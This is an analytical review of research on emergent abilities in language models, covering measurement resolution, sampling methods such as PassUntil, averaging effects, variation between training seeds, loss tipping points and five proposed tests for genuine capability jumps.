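Schaeffer and colleagues define resolution as one divided by the number of questions, which is half a percentage point for a 200-question test. That is the smallest step the score can take, but the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is larger. If two models with accuracies near 50% each answer a separate random set of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference between them is 5 points. Reducing it to 1 point takes 5,000 questions each. (Giving both models the same questions usually helps, because some of the luck then cancels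 out.)

Adding questions improves a test's resolution, as in the larger arithmetic tests, and so does allowing more attempts at each question. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses more attempts, in a method called PassUntil. The method samples answers to a question until r of them are right and estimates the pass rate as r/K, where K is the number of attempts. If r is 1 and the first right answer comes on attempt 20,000, the estimate is 0.005%. To limit the amount of sampling, the team set r at 1 or 2 and stopped at about 100,000 attempts.

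Hu and colleagues explain that reading the probability of the right answer directly from the model generally doesn't work, because a problem can have several valid solutions and a model can build the same text from different tokens. Their own estimate, r/K, is too high on average at such low values of r. For a true pass rate of 1%, it averages about 4.7% when r is 1 and 1.9% when r is 2. This bias matters less when comparing two PassUntil scores than when comparing a PassUntil score with an ordinary accuracy figure.

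Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different data, ranging from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. Using PassUntil, they measured pass rates of around 0.001% in small models, and these rates rose steadily with model size. They then forecast the largest model's results from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, fitting either one curve to the whole test or a separate curve to each question.

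| Test | Actual pass rate | Error with one curve | Error with a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first series | 5.99% | 9% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 21% | 3% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.35% | 9% | 2% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis), second series | 0.26% | 9% | 19% |

The 0.05% in Hu and colleagues' abstract is the best of these eight results, and the forecast reached only 1.6 times beyond the largest model used to make it. But the other results are also respectable for pass rates this low. Emoji Movie was a standard example of emergence, and all the small models would have scored zero on a conventional test.

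PassUntil works only where guessing scores zero. If a model knows the answer to 1% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is 25.75%, and distinguishing that from 25% takes roughly 13,000 questions. If guessing scored zero, the same model would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 questions. PassUntil also scores randomly sampled answers, so it may reveal a small pass rate in a model whose single most likely answer is always wrong. Extra attempts cannot make up for a narrow choice of questions. Hu and colleagues used only 20 questions for each of eight further BIG-Bench tasks, which test whether a model can pick up unusual patterns from examples in the prompt.

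On three of those eight tasks, one or two of the smallest models still scored zero after 100,000 attempts. On the other five, pass rates rose smoothly but faster than the expected law, −log(pass rate) = c/N^α, where N is the number of parameters. The exponent α seemed to grow with model size, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. They prove that a chain of reasoning steps would have the opposite effect if each step followed the law. Better resolution can therefore reveal measurable improvement where scores had looked flat, but the later rise can still be hard to forecast.

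Later work has mostly used a related measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with k chosen by the analyst. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1,000 of 63%, so allowing more attempts can make an ability appear earlier, much as lowering a pass mark does. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted curves to the Pythia model family for values of k up to 10,000. On school mathematics problems, their curve for single attempts levelled off at a pass rate of about 14%, while the curves for 100 attempts or more did not level off.

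Taking thousands of samples per question requires a lot of compute, and two recent papers try to avoid it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) extrapolates to large k from a total of 10,000 samples, assuming that success rates across questions follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates each question's success rate from a calibrated measure of confidence, without that assumption or repeated sampling. Both approaches replace some measurement with a statistical model, which seems riskier for very rare successes than for ordinary scores.

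### Gaps between models

More questions and more attempts sharpen the score of each model tested, but they reveal nothing about the sizes in between. The effect of those gaps is easy to see in the emergence score, the automatic measure that flagged possible jumps in BIG-Bench. For models in order of size, it is

(highest score − lowest score) / √(median squared step)

where a step is the change in score from one model to the next. The result is positive if the highest score belongs to a larger model than the lowest does, and negative otherwise. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) calls the measure "breakthroughness" and sets it beside a second BIG-Bench measure, "linearity", which replaces the median with the mean.

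If five models score 0.25, 0.26, 0.25, 0.27 and 0.60, the range is 0.35 and the steps are 0.01, −0.01, 0.02 and 0.33. The median squared step is 0.00025, and its square root is about 0.016. Dividing the range by that root gives an emergence score of about 22. A perfectly even rise scores exactly the number of steps on both measures, so the baseline here is 4.

| Scores, from smallest model to largest | Emergence score | Linearity | Either measure for an even rise |
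|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.26, 0.25, 0.27, 0.60 | 22 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 0.25, 0.26, 0.25, 0.27, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 | 6 | 4.3 | 6 |
| 0.25, 0.26, 0.25, 0.26, 0.25, 0.27, 0.60 | 35 | 2.6 | 6 |

In the second row, adding two models between the last two lowers the emergence score to what a straight line would get, though the linearity score still shows that the rise is uneven. In the third row, adding two small models that score near chance raises the emergence score by more than half, even though they add no information about the jump. An analyst could therefore raise or lower the emergence score by choosing which models to include.

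The formula uses model size only to put the models in order, so the 26-fold gap between the two largest GPT-3 models counts as one step, as does the roughly fourfold gap between the two smallest. The score is also unreliable when a test is too small to measure small differences. If such a test gives four models a zero and the fifth 0.35, the median step is zero and the emergence score is infinite. A larger test would fix this, but where small models really are level at chance, it also reduces the random differences between them and so tends to raise the score. Schaeffer and colleagues rightly treat a high score as only suggesting emergence, and it is more useful for finding curves to inspect than for declaring a jump.

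If the two new models in the second row had both scored 0.27, there would still be a jump, and its location would be known more precisely. The spacing between models also affects forecasts. In the Pythia experiments, predictions from compute were reliable only when the largest model used for the fit had at least a hundredth of the target model's compute, or about a thirtieth when k was 10,000.

Training extra models at the frontier is expensive, but checkpoints saved during training are a cheaper substitute. The Pythia experiments used eight for each model size. Checkpoints fill the gaps between models imperfectly, because a half-trained large model is not the same as a fully trained smaller one. Anthropic already runs its automated biology tests on several snapshots of each model. Publishing every snapshot's score instead of only the highest would at least show how much of a gain came late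 in training.

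## Averaging over questions, skills and training runs

A point on a capability curve is nearly always an average. A benchmark score averages over questions that draw on different skills, and researchers may also average over several training runs of the same design. Averaging can hide real jumps or make gradual change look abrupt.

### Skills that arrive one at a time

Suppose six models of increasing size take a test that draws equally on four skills, each of which a model either has or lacks.

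| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills arrive at models 2, 3, 4 and 5; each question needs one skill | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| All skills arrive at model 4; each question needs one skill | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Skills arrive at models 2, 3, 4 and 5; each question needs all four | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, every skill appears abruptly, but the score rises in even steps. With a hundred skills, those steps would be too small to see. The score jumps in the second row because the skills appear together. It also jumps in the last row, even though the skills appear at different times.

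Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, use this idea to explain how loss can fall smoothly while particular abilities appear suddenly. They assume that what a model learns comes in indivisible units, or quanta, such as a single fact or the skill of continuing a number sequence. A model learns the most useful quanta first, and the frequency with which text calls for them follows a power law. The k-th quantum is needed for a share of predictions

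p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. If each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it is needed, the reducible loss left after n quanta is proportional to the combined share of all the later ones, which is roughly n^−α. If each quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size N, and the reducible loss falls as N^−α. The result is a smooth scaling law made entirely of jumps.

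The model also suggests forecasting an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 on real language models, which implies that a skill needed half as often should appear at about 1.9 times the model size.

The first test of the idea used artificial data built to have the structure it assumes. The data mixed 500 subtasks, each asking whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The most common subtask made up about a third of the examples, and the hundredth most common only about one in 1,800. When a network learns the hundredth subtask, its accuracy on that subtask rises from 50% to 100%, but its overall accuracy rises by less than 0.03 percentage points. As expected, the networks learned individual subtasks abruptly while the average loss followed a power law.

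The results were less clear-cut on real text, where Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models, from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several. They suggest that predicting a token depends on one quantum in the first case and on many in the second. This interpretation fits almost any result, since a sharp drop counts as one quantum and a gradual fall as many. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that the sharp drops could be noise because there was only one training run per size.

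Their prediction about frequencies is a better test of the theory because it could more easily have turned out wrong. They grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters the smallest model would have to change to predict them better, and treated each group as a rough stand-in for a quantum. The theory predicts a slope of −1.08 on a logarithmic plot of group size against rank. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is consistent with the prediction but also with many other slopes.

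Later researchers have kept the quantization model's idea of discrete skills more often than its details. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, so a single skill need not jump. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization model treats skills as independent and adds up their contributions. Skills that work only in combination can produce a jump even when models acquire them at different sizes, as in the last row of the table. The quantization model is still in use, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends it to cases where developers run short of new text and have to repeat what they have.

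In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for skills that the average conceals during the training of a single model. They trained a network of 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped the output tokens by the shape of their loss curves, the groups matched digit positions, but none isolated carrying a one. They then split each change in loss by the direction the parameters had moved, and grouped tokens again within each direction. Carries made up 97% of one of the new groups.

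By their count, 35.5% of the new groups had a breakthrough after the average loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. I would not rely on that percentage, because their formula finds the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has one. The curves they plot are better evidence, and some bend sharply while the ordinary loss stays smooth. A second network of 40 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, gave similar results for grammatical constructions.

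Conversely, models in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) gradually built up internal features before suddenly mastering the whole task. Some attention patterns do form abruptly, but a sudden gain in output alone does not show that anything inside the model changed suddenly.

### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

An average can also look more abrupt than any of its parts. In this invented example, the score on each group of questions changes by 0.10 at every step.

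| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Hard questions | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The average is flat for three models and then takes off, because the two groups stop moving in opposite directions.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, report this pattern in six multiple-choice tasks with apparent emergence, including MMLU. They tested 56 models and scored each answer as −(1 − p)², where p is the right option's share of the probability on the listed options. Unlike the full Brier score, this score ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options. They identified by eye the compute at which accuracy starts to rise sharply, about 3 × 10^22 operations for MMLU. They measured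 each question's difficulty by its average score among models below that threshold, then sorted the questions by difficulty and divided them into ten equal groups, or three for some analyses.

On hard questions, scores first fell with scale and then rose. On easy questions they rose, fell and rose again, with the second rise starting near the threshold. Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions contain a distraction that models learn to follow before they learn to resist it. One MMLU question asks which way heat doesn't flow, and small models gave a high probability to the option that would be right without the "doesn't". (They gave just as much to another wrong option, which the explanation doesn't cover.)

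Some of the cancellation is arithmetic, because if the overall average is flat, a rise in one group must come with a fall in another. The finding is therefore that the groups move at all, and sorting the questions by average score could cause part of that movement. Suppose small models are only guessing, but models of similar size guess alike. The questions with the best average will then tend to be those on which mid-sized models guessed well, because mid-sized models resemble the largest number of others. As model size increased, scores would rise and then fall in the easy group, and fall and then rise in the hard group, even if no model had learned anything.

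Wu and Lo have evidence that the pattern is not purely an artefact of the sorting. The same sorting did not produce it on ARC and HellaSwag, where accuracy improves steadily. But small models aren't just guessing on those tests, so the comparison is imperfect. A better test would be to sort the questions with half of the small models and draw the trends with the other half.

The pattern also depends on the metric. When Wu and Lo used accuracy, the hard questions no longer showed a clear recovery. When they used the raw probability of the right answer, without dividing it by the total probability of the listed options, the declines disappeared on two of the three main tasks, arithmetic and questions in Persian.

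Their forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses only models below the threshold:

1. Split the questions into three groups by difficulty and set the middle group aside.
2. Fit a fifth-degree polynomial to the easy group's scores against log compute, and a quadratic to the hard group's.
3. Extend both curves past the threshold and average them.
4. Convert the result to accuracy with a straight line fitted to the small models, shifted to match their average accuracy.

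The method predicted the rise on MMLU, but an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy did not. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve did reasonably well but did not predict the acceleration.

This test is weaker than it sounds, because Wu and Lo found the threshold by looking at the larger models, which a real forecaster could not do. A quadratic fitted to a dip must also turn upwards eventually, so the predicted rise is partly built into the method. Higher-degree curves forecast badly, and on MMLU the fifth-degree curve failed when Wu and Lo lowered the cutoff to about 2 × 10^22 operations. Still, the approach directly addresses Wei's objection, since it looks for a usable trend within scores that are flat on average.

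### Lucky and unlucky training runs

Training starts from random parameter values and usually takes the data in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and two runs that differ only in their seeds can end up with different abilities. Most capability curves have one run per model size, so analysts can't use them to separate the effect of scale from luck.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports experiments in which researchers trained many models. The experiments covered two kinds of small network trained from scratch on artificial tasks, a grammar task, and two existing language models that the researchers partly reset.

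| Task | Models | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 40-digit numbers after training on up to 35 digits | 1 to 12 layers, or 6 layers at seven widths | 200 |
| Counting through 60 numbers after training on up to 30 | 1 to 8 layers, or 4 layers at eight widths | 250 |
| Turning English statements into questions | 3 to 6 layers | 80 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters | 80, or 20 for some mixes with the larger model |

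At many sizes, the addition scores had two peaks, one for runs that failed and one for runs that succeeded. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from the low peak to the high one. The mean rose more gradually, and so did the share of runs that got more than 20% right, with one exception. A curve drawn from single runs jumps when one run fails and the next succeeds. In the counting task, one seed produced a sharp jump and another a nearly straight line, with the same data and settings.

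The two peaks remained when the team re-scored each addition by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous counterpart of exact match. Loss on MMLU also had two peaks, although loss on the training data had only one. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about metrics therefore can't explain these jumps.

The chance of success did not rise smoothly everywhere. Among the addition networks, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at the second-smallest width, which the team interprets as the minimum capacity for the task. This real jump from impossible to possible came at a smaller size than the jump in the most common score.

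The mean does not always make a change look gradual, either. In the grammar task, a network can learn the correct rule, which is to move the main verb to the front of the sentence, or a wrong one, which is to move the first verb. When the share of training sentences that favour the correct rule reached 10%, mean accuracy jumped from near zero to 80%. The mean can also hide a change completely. With a 90% share, three-layer networks all scored around 70%, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored zero. If seven in ten six-layer networks had scored 100% and the rest zero, the mean would still have been 70%. In the counting task, mean accuracy fell and then recovered as the networks got wider. It fell because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving throughout.

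### Which summary to use

Suppose that every run scores either 0.25 or 0.95, and that the chance of the higher score rises with model size.

| Model size | Chance of 0.95 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The mean rises fairly steadily, while the median jumps between sizes 2 and 3 because here it switches when the chance of success passes 50%. The median is also unstable in small samples. With five runs at size 2, it would be 0.95 about 32% of the time.

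A developer who trains one model at each size would see neither column. About 68% of the time, the four scores would show a single clean jump of 0.70, and about 28% of the time they would fall at least once as size increased. The clean jump would come at size 3 about 29% of the time, and at size 2 or size 4 about 19% of the time each. It would be a real difference between two models, and anyone using them would notice it, but it would be poor evidence that the ability needs a model of that size.

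The mean is a sensible summary for a researcher comparing two training recipes over many runs. It is less useful to a developer about to train one large model, since no run at size 2 will score 0.53. The median is worse for safety planning, because a planner who sees only 0.25 could be falsely reassured despite a 40% chance of a 0.95 score. The developer needs separate figures for the chance of success and the score of a successful run.

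A regulator watching several developers has even more reason to look at the chance of success. If five developers each train one model at size 1, and the results are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one model scores 0.95. At least one developer could easily have a model with the ability two sizes before the median moves.

### From small models to large ones

The MMLU experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* comes closest to real language models, but its setup still differs considerably from them. The team reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each Qwen model, then continued training on a mix of news text and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions in the mix, most of the smaller models scored near zero because they gave no valid answer. With 10%, they split into one cluster near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing.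 With more than 20%, they all scored around 25% or higher. The split therefore mainly separates models that had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question from those that had not.

Resetting the layers that produce the answer may exaggerate how much luck affects the answer format. It may also understate its effect elsewhere, because all the runs shared the rest of a trained model. The addition and counting tasks are limited because they test networks on longer problems than any in training, where earlier studies had already found that seeds matter a great deal.

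Full training runs vary, though not on every measure. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compared eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly, even when the data came in the same order, but HellaSwag scores were relatively stable. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes repeated Pythia-style runs as broadly stable, with a few outliers. In fine-tuning experiments with a 1,000-question test, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between runs was roughly twice the usual margin of error from the choice of questions.

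Average scores over many tests are steadier than scores on single tests. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average score of the standard recipe stayed between 54.0 and 54.5 across three seeds, while the measured effect of a new recipe on one grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. Composite indexes, which average over whole benchmarks, are probably somewhat steadier too, but they can hide a jump in a single ability.

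These results don't establish that the scores of frontier models have two peaks. Eight seeds are enough to show a wide spread but not to show much about its shape, and no one will train a frontier model 80 times. The larger Qwen model was more consistent than the smaller one on the same 10% mix, so scale may remove the luck from any given ability. I suspect luck then matters for harder abilities that are only just within reach, which are the ones safety evaluators worry about most. Developers could get some idea of the spread by repeating the less expensive stages of training, such as fine-tuning, with several seeds and publishing every score.

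## Jumps that continuous metrics do not remove

In the addition experiment, the scores of successful and failed runs remained clearly separated even on a continuous metric, so changing the metric does not remove every jump. Three more studies report sudden changes under continuous measures, in language models with 3.6 million to 32 billion parameters. The strength of their evidence varies considerably.

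### A tipping point in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, roughly 60 to 70 per model. They ran twelve tests and plotted the scores against pre-training loss, the loss on the training text. On each test, the points from all three models fell on a single curve. A smaller model scored about the same as a larger one once it had trained long enough to reach the same loss.

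Scores rose from the start on eight of the tests, but on the other four they stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then climbed. Those four were MMLU; C-Eval, a Chinese exam-style test; GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

Du and colleagues re-scored the MMLU and C-Eval checkpoints with two continuous metrics, the probability of the right option and the Brier score, where lower is better. The probability began to rise at the same tipping point as accuracy. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this does not support the mirage argument because the score was still no better than guessing. Right answers fall evenly on A, B, C and D, so a model that always puts all its probability on A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives each letter 0.25 scores 0.75. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to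 0.75 without using the question at all, just by no longer favouring one letter. Scores fell below 0.75 only past the tipping point.

They make the same objection to the LaMDA re-scoring, where the Brier score had removed the jumps. By their calculation, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on those tasks. This result depends on their assumption that the published scores had been divided by the number of options, but their general point is sound that a curve can be smooth while most of it lies below the guessing level.

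They propose a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. With guessing set to zero, performance at loss L is

f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where η is the tipping point and f grows as the loss falls. For models trained on equal amounts of data, they also assume the scaling law L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The ability then appears at a size of N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters, which would explain why earlier researchers saw abilities arrive at a particular model size.

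Du and colleagues found a change in slope rather than a jump. Scores are flat until the loss reaches 2.2, after which performance "gradually climbs". The finding supports the claim that gains are unpredictable better than the claim that they are sharp, because forecasters have no trend to extend while scores are at chance.

The evidence is also limited because the continuous metrics were applied only to the two exam tests, MMLU and C-Eval, so the result for mathematics rests on exact match. On C-Eval's 1,346 questions, a single checkpoint's score has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, which is enough to hide a slight early rise. The margin on MMLU is 0.7 points.

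Results from Pythia and from Meta's LLaMA models support the link between loss and scores on easier tests, but Du and colleagues could not use either family to check the tipping point. The largest Pythia model does not beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers released no intermediate checkpoints. The evidence for the tipping point therefore comes from one team's models, which share one architecture and one mix of data.

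### Learning the answer format

On MMLU and C-Eval, models must answer with a letter, a format that small models handle badly. A late rise in scores could therefore come from a model learning to match answers to letters, even if its knowledge has been growing all along. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, collects published ARC Challenge scores that show how much the format matters. Both columns below come from tests with 25 worked examples in the prompt.

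| Model | Each option scored separately | Model picks a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 59.4% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 60.2% | 78.6% |

The last two models differ by less than 1 point in one format and by 11 in the other. A continuous metric would not remove this kind of gain, because the model itself has changed. But the model may have become better at taking tests without knowing more science. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024) tracked both formats while training a 1.6-billion-parameter model and judged separate scoring the more reliable measure of progress.

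The letter format cannot explain all four of Du and colleagues' tipping points. GSM8K is not multiple choice, yet its scores began to rise at the same loss. Scores on RACE, a reading test with a prompt much like MMLU's, improved from the start, and Du and colleagues suggest that RACE is easier. Still, the letter format probably accounts for part of MMLU's flat stretch, because Bhagia and colleagues forecast MMLU accuracy well from models of at most 1.3 billion parameters when they scored the options separately. Scoring Du and colleagues' checkpoints the same way would show how much of the flat stretch is due to the format.

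### The horizontal axis

Plotting scores against loss is also an analyst's choice, and it affects how sudden a rise looks. Suppose that loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, and that a score rises only while the loss goes from 2.3 to 2.1. That drop in loss takes (2.3/2.1)^20, or about 6.2, times as much compute. If the models on the chart run from a loss of 4.0 down to 2.1, the rise takes up about 11% of the chart's width when the horizontal axis shows loss, 14% when it shows compute on a log scale, and 84% when it shows compute on a linear scale.

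| Horizontal axis | Share of the width |
|---|---|
| Loss | 11% |
| Compute, logarithmic scale | 14% |
| Compute, linear scale | 84% |

The same rise looks abrupt on the first two axes and gradual on the third. If developers quadruple their compute every year, the rise takes about 16 months. The conversion also depends heavily on the assumed scaling law. With an irreducible loss of 1.7 and the same exponent, the rise would take about 3,300 times as much compute instead of six times as much.

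Within one training run, rescaling the horizontal axis cannot change the checkpoint at which scores start to rise, so a flat stretch stays flat. Comparisons between models depend more on the choice of axis. When Du and colleagues plotted scores against compute, the three models no longer followed the same curve on most tests, because models of different sizes need different amounts of compute to reach a given loss. A single loss threshold therefore corresponds to a different amount of compute for each model size.

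Pooling many models can hide a threshold. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of two leaderboard snapshots, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, that found no sharp transition with size on any of twelve benchmarks. This is evidence against a universal critical size, but weaker evidence against a threshold within any one family, because families trained on different data could each change abruptly at a different size and still produce a gradual average.

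Du and colleagues acknowledge that loss values are not comparable between models with different training text or tokenizers. One remedy is to measure loss per character on a common text. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about −0.95 between such a measure and scores across 31 models and twelve benchmarks. But a high correlation does not rule out a tipping point. Du and colleagues found a correlation of −0.90 between loss and MMLU scores, despite the long flat stretch in those scores.

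Analysts of a single training run face similar choices. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) plots the same runs against updates and tokens, and lists several rules for deciding when a sudden change happened. Different rules can give different dates. If the scores at successive checkpoints are 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1 and 1, the flat part ends at the third checkpoint, the score first passes 0.1 at the fourth, and the steepest rise comes between the fifth and sixth.

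### Attention patterns that form abruptly

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside the model for the cause of sudden gains. They used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten training runs per size. The four tasks were to finish a repeated string, complete a repeated word, continue a numbered list, and work out which of two people a sentence refers to. Each task was a single prompt with one correct next token, and they counted an ability as acquired at the first checkpoint where that token was the most likely.

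Larger models learned the tasks earlier on average, though the timing varied between runs. In the plotted runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between neighbouring checkpoints. These checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step training run.

Probability is a continuous metric, but it can still make a gain look more sudden than it was, because a probability that grows by the same factor at every step looks flat on a chart from 0 to 1 until the last step or two. A logarithmic plot would help show whether the model had been improving steadily before the jump.

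The team's causal test does not depend on the shape of a curve. An attention head is a part of the model that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on. For each head, the team took the attention pattern from the first checkpoint with the ability and inserted it into the previous checkpoint. Inserting the 16 most influential patterns together recovered most of the missing performance. In the string task, one of these heads attended to the previous token and another found the text to copy.

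This is good evidence that the earlier checkpoint lacked the right attention patterns and could already do much of the rest. It is less clear that the checkpoint almost had the ability, because an inserted pattern determines which tokens the model attends to, and copying is mostly a matter of attending to the right ones. The team also chose the 16 heads on the same prompt that they used for the test, though some heads recur across prompts. In the 410-million-parameter model, the sets for different copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% expected by chance.

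Different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times, which is partly why the team studied them individually. A benchmark that averages over many prompts would therefore show a more gradual rise.

Baherwani and colleagues' experiments on artificial data are harder to explain by the choice of metric. They trained small transformers to predict rows of cells, where each cell depends on three cells in the previous row. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. With longer rows, it stayed level and then dropped suddenly, and with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When they biased attention towards the relevant cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps regardless of row length. The metric was the same throughout, so it cannot explain why some curves were smooth and others abrupt. They caution that their language models all had fewer than a billion parameters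 and that the tasks were elementary.

### Several measures that change together

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, used five random seeds to train a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They generated text at each checkpoint and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. Between epochs 230 and 250, the average length of correct words rose sharply, the number of different wrong words peaked, and two statistics on the spread of correct and wrong words shifted. The loss fell smoothly throughout. Hong and Hong argue that the transition cannot be an artefact of the metric, because independent measures changed at the same time on an ordinary linear time axis.

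The measures are not independent, however. One of them, the index of dispersion, is the variance of a count divided by its mean, and Hong and Hong calculate it for windows of 21 words. For correct words it went from about 1 to well below 1, and for wrong words it did the reverse. Suppose each word has an independent chance q of being correct. The number of correct words in a window then has mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q), which gives

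dispersion of correct words = 1 − q

dispersion of wrong words = q

As q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9. This swap would occur even if the model improved at a steady rate. The other statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from a Poisson distribution, would shift similarly.

All the measures also depend on exact matching, since one wrong character usually makes a word incorrect. The timing is also less close than claimed, because the growth in correct vocabulary speeds up over epochs 250 to 400. The brief peak in wrong words may deserve a closer look, but overall this is weak evidence of a jump.

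### In-context learning as a rival explanation

Lu and colleagues (2024) attribute many reported jumps instead to in-context learning, a model's capacity to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Berti and colleagues report that Lu's team tested four model families on 22 tasks and, without such examples, found emergence on only two, one that relies on memory and one on grammar. Lu and colleagues conclude that the supposed abilities combine in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. Gopher's TruthfulQA result fits this account, since most of its jump depended on the ten sample questions.

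Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, objects that a model does nothing without an input, so there is no principled way to credit an ability to the prompt instead of the model. This is right to the extent that a model that can use examples differs from one that can't. But Lu and colleagues could still be right that dozens of apparent jumps share one cause, in which case forecasters would need to predict one general ability instead of dozens of separate ones.

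Some of the best evidence for this comes from Elhady and colleagues (2025). They continued training two copies of a Llama 2 model on text in another language, adding some English for only one copy. Both copies reached almost the same loss in the new language. In Basque, the copy trained with some English gained eight points on multiple-choice tests between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never made a similar gain. The copy without English had lost nearly all its in-context learning ability within the first 2,000 steps. Equal loss therefore does not guarantee equal ability when the training data differ, a case that Du and colleagues' claim does not cover.

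Putting examples in the prompt does not always produce a tipping point, though. Du and colleagues also used them for TriviaQA and RACE, where scores rose from the start. It is also unclear whether in-context learning as a whole emerges suddenly. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) finds that a standard measure of it mostly reflects copying of repeated text, and cites evidence that the measure correlates poorly with performance on wider in-context tasks. Baherwani and colleagues' tasks also test copying, so their results may not extend to in-context learning as a whole.

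Models trained to follow instructions often need no examples, which is apparent evidence against Lu and colleagues' hypothesis. They reply that this training produces implicit in-context learning, an explanation that makes the hypothesis difficult to test. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compares instruction-tuned models with their base versions and supports their view, concluding that scale helps models draw on what they learned in pretraining. Berti and colleagues question whether Lu and colleagues' findings still apply to the much stronger models released since.

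### What a jump must survive

As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, a sudden change in behaviour need not be abrupt inside the model. Zhao recommends checking for hidden scores, subgroups of questions, prompt effects and internal signs of progress before accepting a claim of emergence. Together with the weaknesses in these studies, that suggests five tests:

1. The gain should appear under a continuous score and its logarithm, with the guessing level marked on the chart.
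2. It should remain when the analyst changes the prompt and the answer format. If it disappears, the change may be in how the model handles the test.
3. It should remain with more questions, more training runs and more closely spaced checkpoints. If halving the spacing also halves the gap, the curve has a slope and not a jump.
4. A claim of steepness should hold on more than one reasonable horizontal axis, or else name the axis it depends on.
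5. Changing a specific mechanism inside the model should bring out the ability or remove it.

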